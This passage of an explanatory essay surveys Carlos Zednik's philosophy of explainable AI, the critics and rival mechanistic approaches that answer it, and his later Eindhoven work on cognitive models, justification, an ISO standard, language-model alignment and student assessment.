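Both strategies end at −1, so one can't tell from the network's answers which it uses. Zednik and Jäkel's imaginary experiment with the white bars had posed the same difficulty. But the strategies produce different intermediate values. Just after the 3, a network that follows the recursive strategy should hold −1, the value of the inner bracket, while one that follows the cumulative strategy should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues fed the network's internal activity at each symbol into a second network, the diagnostic classifier, compared the number it produced with the two predictions, and found that the cumulative strategy fitted better.

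This answers a how-question, but Zednik sees two drawbacks. A diagnostic classifier gives a developer no obvious way to change the system's behaviour, and researchers have to think of the possible strategies in advance. If the network used a third strategy, the comparison could at best show that neither guess fitted well.

### What came from cognitive science

Besides Marr's levels, Zednik took methods of explanation from cognitive science. Cognitive scientists answer how-questions by modelling a process in abstract terms and where-questions by locating its steps in the brain, and he expects the creators of AI systems to answer such questions in similar ways. Some models in cognitive science, including dynamical ones, describe the brain without treating each variable as a symbol for something in the world. He suggests that explainable AI may likewise have to give up some explanations in familiar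 terms and rely on mathematical approximations that still let people predict and change a system's behaviour.

In Zednik's 2011 paper and his work with Jäkel, the people who wanted an explanation were scientists. In his framework for explaining AI, he adds tellers, applicants and regulators as stakeholders, and judges an explanation partly by whether it helps them do what their role requires. He points out that even Marr's cash register had such users, including cashiers, customers and tax auditors, although Marr did not build his account around them.

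### Interpretability since 2019

Research on how-questions has since grown into its own field, mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as explaining how trained neural networks work by uncovering their mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

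The sparse autoencoder, a newer tool, overcomes a limitation of the techniques that Zednik reviewed. He had found that feature detectors allow intervention but need concentrated information, while diagnostic classifiers can handle distributed information but do not allow intervention. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a chapter that appeared in book form in 2026, describes a 2023 study of a small language model by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity of many neurons down into simpler patterns. From a layer of 512 neurons they extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. These features are distributed over many neurons but also allow intervention,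 since activating one changed the model's output in a predictable way.

### Critics and rivals

In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) argues that Zednik's framework concerns what people need to know and neglects social and ethical values. It also leaves out ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists, who assess explanations too. Kasirzadeh's example is Nora, a competent job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. A full explanation would cover the training data, the learning process, the design of the algorithm, the features chosen to represent Nora, and Nora's own details. The design matters because a different one might have produced a different decision.

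Zednik can answer part of this, because his examiners include regulators and an answer to a why-question can expose discrimination. But knowing that a program associates foreign birth with risk does not settle whether a bank may use it, and none of the four questions is about that. Zednik also distinguishes the program a system runs from the learning algorithm that produced it, and his how-questions concern only the program. Kasirzadeh is right that Nora might reasonably ask about both.

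Some philosophers object to tailoring explanations to an audience, or to post hoc explanation in general. Knoks and Raleigh survey this debate in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*. They report Juan Durán's view that different audiences may need different information, but that this does not affect what an explanation is. Zednik could reply that a person's role determines which question matters, and the question then determines what counts as a correct answer. For example, the claim that the tank network recognises tanks is false no matter who hears it.

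Durán's other complaint, which is harder to meet, is that a simplified model such as LIME's explains a system only if the two are connected in the right way, and that nobody spells out the connection. Zednik doesn't spell it out either. Knoks and Raleigh think such models can give real understanding, but they see a special difficulty with neural networks. Unlike a physicist who simplifies a process, someone who simplifies an opaque network does not know what the simplification leaves out. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends explainable AI's preference for explanations that people can follow over complete ones.

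According to Knoks and Raleigh, Boris Babic and colleagues argue that regulators of medical AI should demand reliable performance instead of explanations. Zednik had already answered a similar suggestion, that opacity is a problem only for a system's creators, by pointing out that AI systems have many kinds of stakeholders. A rejected applicant cannot learn what counted against them from a system's good track record, even if that record may satisfy the bank.

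The most direct challenge comes from Kästner and Crook, philosophers who share Zednik's interest in mechanisms. Their *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) accepts his account of opacity but calls it "crucially incomplete" to picture explainable AI as a set of methods that each serve particular people in particular situations. They argue that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole. They cite CLIP, an image-recognition model that identified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A heatmap could highlight the label but could not show why the model relied on it rather than the fruit. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the error.

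Kästner and Crook's main example of a better approach is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of how an image-recognition network detects curves. The researchers sorted neurons into families by what they respond to and traced their connections back to the input. They tested their account with artificial images, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to reproduce the mechanism. The two networks responded very similarly. Zednik's framework allows such work, which is a thorough way of answering a how-question. But he assesses techniques one at a time and says little about how to combine their results, and the curve study depended on combining them.

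Rabiza goes further and proposes mechanistic explanation as a general strategy for explainable AI, using the curve study as one of two main examples. Zednik had found mechanistic explanations in Beer's work on the simulated agent, but in 2019 he did not require explanations of AI to be mechanistic. Rabiza adopts Zednik's point about stakeholders and argues that a mechanistic explanation with several levels can serve them all, because it can give developers fine detail and users an outline.

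A strict mechanist may object that a neural network is mathematics, with no definite physical parts. Rabiza replies that an outline of its functional parts is enough for most purposes in explainable AI. Size is a more serious problem. The curve study covered a family of ten neurons in a 22-layer network, and the Anthropic study used a single-layer model, so neither shows that researchers can take a large system apart completely.

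Rabiza also concedes that explanations of this kind require technical knowledge, which a loan applicant may not have. Zednik had considered that possibility in 2019 and suggested that society might accept some explanations that only specialists can follow, as it already does in science, and rely on expert witnesses in court to protect everyone else's rights.

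## What has he worked on at Eindhoven, and what does he say about AI in public?

### Explainable AI in science

In his 2019 framework, Zednik treated explainable AI as a remedy for opacity. In his next paper, he and Hannes Boelsen argue that it can also lead scientists, who are among the specialists able to follow technical explanations, to regularities and hypotheses they had not considered. They set out the argument in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), while both were at Magdeburg. The final version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), came out after Zednik had moved to Eindhoven.

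Zednik and Boelsen's main example is Deep Patient, a neural network that predicts which diseases a patient is likely to develop. The philosopher Emily Sullivan had accepted that its predictions are reliable but doubted that medical scientists could learn much from them. Nobody knows whether the network tracks the causes of disease or accidents in the data, such as doctors testing some kinds of patient more often than others. Sullivan called this "link uncertainty" and distinguished it from opacity. Zednik and Boelsen count it as a kind of opacity, because the scientists lack an answer to a why-question.

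SHAP can help by estimating how much each input contributed to a result. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) illustrate the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15, and adding Alice costs $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50. For a patient's predicted risk of type 2 diabetes, SHAP treats weight, age and family background like the passengers, and the risk like the fare. If the risk turns out to depend on something that nobody had connected with the disease, researchers have a new lead.

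SHAP does not show whether a factor causes the disease. To investigate causes, Zednik and Boelsen turn to counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change for the output to change. They discuss the Counterfactory, a tool from neurocat, a company where Zednik had spent time in early 2020 learning about industrial uses of AI. For a rejected loan application, the tool might show that a higher income or lower monthly expenses would have improved the credit score. In an imaginary medical case, it might show that a patient's predicted risk of diabetes falls if the patient loses weight and also has no sleep apnoea. Such a result could prompt an experiment on whether excess weight leads to diabetes only in people who also have sleep apnoea.

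Zednik and Boelsen see an important difference between the two cases. The loan applicant wants the bank's program to give a different answer, so they need only a counterfactual about the program. The scientist wants to know about patients, and the program may be wrong about them. In their 2020 draft, Zednik and Boelsen nevertheless called the scientist's use "causal inference", but the abstract of the published paper mentions only starting points for investigating "(potentially)" causal relationships.

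Their last proposal is that a description of a network could suggest a hypothesis about the brain, because a network trained to recognise objects may have acquired an algorithm like the brain's. In a study by Cichy and colleagues, people and a network processed the same 118 pictures. For every pair of pictures, the researchers measured how differently each layer of the network responded to the two, and did the same for brain regions and for each millisecond of brain activity. They compared the patterns of differences and found that the network captured the stages of human vision in space and time. Zednik and Boelsen thought that further research would probably confirm the resulting hypothesis. But two systems can match in this way and still follow different procedures, as Zednik had stressed in his work with Jäkel.

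### Cognitive models of AI systems

Zednik also thought that explainable AI could learn from cognitive science. He has managed an Eindhoven project on this idea since January 2021, with Céline Budding as a member. *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* (Budding and Zednik, 2024) begins with the idea, taken from the European Union's ethics guidelines, that people can trust an AI system only if they can accurately describe its behaviour and control it. A bank should be able to predict that its credit program will treat women and men equally. A car manufacturer should know how to correct a vision system that fails to detect cyclists.

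In their view, most existing techniques help with only one of these tasks. "Top-down" techniques resemble psychology. They start from a system's behaviour and build a simpler model that reproduces it, as LIME does for a single case. Such a model can predict what the system will do, but the system may work differently inside, so an engineer cannot be sure from the model what to adjust. "Bottom-up" techniques resemble neuroscience. One generates the artificial image that most strongly activates a chosen unit in a network. The image may show that the unit responds to pointy ears, but not whether the network uses that unit to recognise cats or how the whole network will behave.

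For Budding and Zednik, a cognitive model describes the algorithm that produces a behaviour. It has to reproduce the behaviour and correspond to something in the physical system, so it can support both prediction and intervention. The two authors find two recent methods that already work roughly like this, although the developers may not have had cognitive science in mind.

Causal abstraction analysis is one of them, and their example is a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. Researchers might guess that it first adds X and Y to get a subtotal, then adds Z. They search the network for a place whose activity plays the role of the subtotal. Suppose the network is adding 1, 2 and 3, so the subtotal is 3. The researchers intervene by replacing the activity at that place with the activity recorded there when the network was adding 4, 5 and 6, for which the subtotal is 9. If they guessed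 the algorithm correctly and found the right place, the answer should change from 6 to 12, which is 9 + 3.

The diagnostic classifiers that Zednik assessed in 2019 did not allow this kind of intervention. Like those classifiers, causal abstraction analysis requires researchers to think of candidate algorithms in advance. Budding and Zednik concede that there may be far too many candidates for a task as complex as predicting the next word of a text, and they suggest borrowing candidates from engineering, as cognitive scientists often do.

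The other method is mechanistic interpretability. Elhage and colleagues studied how language models pick up patterns from the text they are given. In a very small model, they found components called induction heads. If "David Marr" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Marr" more likely after the next "David". The researchers found the same components in larger models, and disabling them greatly reduced the ability to pick up patterns. Budding and Zednik warn that many abilities may be spread over too many layers to locate this way, and that intervening on one component could damage other abilities.

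In the abstract of a talk with the same title at Umeå University, Zednik wrote that cognitive models "are needed" if explainable AI is to promote fairness, robustness and high performance. The paper concludes only that explainable AI "could benefit" from them. Its examples support only this weaker claim, since one is simple addition and the other began with a toy model.

### Explanation and justification

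Another reason to explain a system, mentioned in Pauli's interview with Zednik, is to justify what it does. Zednik and Philippe Verreault-Julien discuss this in *Can XAI Justify?*, a chapter that Eindhoven University of Technology dates to 9 December 2025. Juan Durán, who had criticised tailoring explanations to their audience, co-edited the collection it appeared in.

Zednik's earlier work treated explanation and justification as closely connected. In 2020 he and Boelsen wrote that answering a why-question means "justifying the model's behavior through reasons". They called a patient's being overweight a good reason for Deep Patient to predict diabetes, and old age a bad one. SHAP could show which factor mattered, but judging whether it is a good reason takes medical knowledge. That judgment can easily go wrong, as theirs did about age, which doctors do regard as a risk factor for type 2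 diabetes.

Babic and colleagues argue that explanation and justification should be kept separate, and that a system can be justified even if nobody can explain it. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood to find out whether he has an infection, because that is easier than going to his doctor. This motive explains what he did but does not justify it, since a test at the doctor's would have put nobody else at risk. Conversely, an appeal court can uphold a judge's decision by examining the reasons in the written opinion, without finding out what actually moved the judge.

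They think that techniques such as LIME and SHAP seem to offer motivating reasons but do not. LIME's simple formula amounts to a straight line that follows the curved boundary between accepted and rejected applicants only near one applicant, so the next applicant gets a different line and a different explanation. These techniques do not supply normative reasons either, because a mathematical approximation does not track what is morally important.

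Their main case is a system that ranks 100 people waiting for a kidney. The first 50 places go to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the other 50 go to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues think he is owed a moral justification, which might refer to how much each patient needs a kidney and how long each is likely to live with it, or to the principle that race must not count. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking. Someone might defend a ranking decided by coin tosses as neutral, but Babic and colleagues doubt it would be an acceptable way to distribute organs in ordinary circumstances.

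This is a strong argument that an explanation is not enough, but a weaker argument that people can do without one. To check that race did not count, someone has to find out what the ranking depends on. The same difficulty arises in Babic and colleagues' own flu example, in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. Babic and colleagues say that this may be acceptable if the white patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if the system is worse at recognising illness in Black patients. Finding out which is true means asking why the system selects the patients it does, which is one of Zednik's questions.

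They also deny that trust requires understanding. People trust paracetamol because of its long record and because they trust its regulators, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Budding and Zednik could accept part of this, since clinical trials let doctors predict what a drug will do. The remaining disagreement is about control, and whether people should trust a system they would not know how to correct.

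### Standards, vehicles and law enforcement

Zednik has also tried to put his ideas about explanation into practice. From September 2023 to February 2024 he worked on an international standard, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Technical Expertise on Standard ISO/IEC TS6254*. His proposal to StandICT.eu, a European programme that supports experts working on standards, was titled *Philosophical Contributions on TS6254*. In it he offered to set out the conditions and best practices of explainability, which he said would help small firms and others develop trustworthy AI.

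The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the first edition in September 2025 as a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. Like Zednik's framework, it matches methods of explanation to what different stakeholders want to achieve. Its table of contents lists ten kinds of stakeholder, including users, developers, auditors and regulators, while Zednik's framework had six. It also covers systems that people can understand from the start, which Zednik had set aside. ISO credits a joint technical committee with preparing the document, so it is unclear how much of it reflects his advice. The idea of fitting explanations to stakeholders was also not his alone, since he had taken his six roles from Tomsett and colleagues.

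He manages a project on explainable AI for autonomous vehicles, part of a programme called ROBUST AI, which runs from September 2022 to August 2027. His paper with Budding takes its example of undetected cyclists from the same field. With Vincent Müller he managed Eindhoven's part in popAI, which ended in September 2023. The aim of that project was to find ways for AI to support law enforcement while protecting privacy and fundamental rights.

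### Language models and students

Zednik's more recent projects concern language models. Eindhoven University of Technology's *AlignAI* lists him and Martijn Willemsen, who works on human-technology interaction, as recipients of a grant from September 2024. AlignAI is a European network that will train 17 doctoral researchers to study how to align language models with human values, with explainability and fairness as guiding principles, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The network applies this work to education, mental health and news, and in each area researchers from the social sciences and humanities work with researchers from technical fields. The partners named in the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence's *alignAI* include universities, the news publisher DPG Media and Denmark's capital region. The network runs until August 2028, according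 to Idiap's *ALIGNAI*.

Eindhoven has four of the doctoral positions. Zednik and Lambèr Royakkers supervise the philosophical one. Eindhoven University of Technology advertised it in 2024 as *PhD on Philosophical Constraints on the Explainability and Fairness of LLMs*. The researcher will develop a framework for judging how explainable and fair a language model is. The work might include deciding when a network's internal representations justify saying it has a concept, or whether an intervention on those representations has succeeded.

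Zednik also studies how universities should assess students who write with AI. A teacher who receives a good essay can no longer be sure that the student wrote it. In *Assessing students' DRIVE*, Oliveira, Zednik and colleagues (2025) propose that teachers also assess the student's conversation with the chatbot. DRIVE stands for "Directive Reasoning Interaction" and "Visible Expertise". Under this proposal, teachers would look at how well the student steers the conversation and how much knowledge of the subject they bring to it.

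Oliveira and colleagues classified 1,450 prompts from 70 graded essays in one bachelor's and one master's course. Students' scores for their chatbot conversations correlated strongly with their essay marks. But students with high essay marks mostly used the chatbot to improve their text, while those with high conversation scores used it to develop ideas. Students with below-average scores tended to ask for basic information or hand over the task. The researchers infer that the method of assessment may influence how students use AI, and that marking only the essay may encourage them to polish their prose.

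*Grading feels like a Turing test* (2025), from the 4TU Centre for Engineering Education, concludes from the correlation that chat logs can "reliably identify learning". The study does not establish that much. It looked at conversations because essay marks had become an uncertain guide to what students know, but it then compared the conversations with those marks. Able students might also do well on both without learning anything from the conversation. The findings apply mainly to argumentative academic writing, according to the same announcement.

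### Public views

Zednik gave his general views on AI in the interview with Pauli on 30 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. He did not think that AI as a whole was overhyped, and called it "a technology that cannot be stopped". But he complained that people equated AI with machine learning, and machine learning with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. He said that some problems need other methods. Deep learning has advanced a great deal since then, and much of his later work is about language models that depend on it.

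He also said engineers needed a better way to repair such systems. If a system was biased, their main option was to change the data or the settings and train it again, which took a long time and could introduce random variations. Zednik wanted explainable AI to find the part of a neural network causing the problem, so engineers could change only that part. He was working on this with a doctoral student, probably Budding. Their 2024 paper describes methods that might do this, but leaves open whether they will work on large systems.

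He said that any technology with as much impact as AI should be regulated "at least for things like safety and reliability". He thought companies would benefit from clear rules because they would know what they may develop and how best to do it. He also wanted to leave room for innovation, and complained that regulation was slow and that academic ethicists had sometimes been too little involved. He saw no easy solution, but thought that teaching ethics to engineers would help.

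He was wary of leaving the rules to companies, because a large technology firm might hire ethicists to write a code of conduct and then defend reprehensible behaviour by saying it had followed its own code. Zednik thought this "ethics whitewashing" showed the need for outside regulation or standards, and two years later he was working on such a standard himself.

He returned to the subject in April 2024, when he became an associate of Eindhoven's AI institute, EAISI. In the university's announcement, he said that AI was revolutionising fields such as medicine and education and that its development should take account of "human and ecological well-being". He wanted the institute's researchers to argue for effective governance and oversight as well as advance the technology. These views are consistent with what he had told Pauli, but broader. In 2021 he had described himself as "not primarily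 an ethicist" and asked for rules on safety and reliability. By 2024 he named governance as one of his own research subjects.
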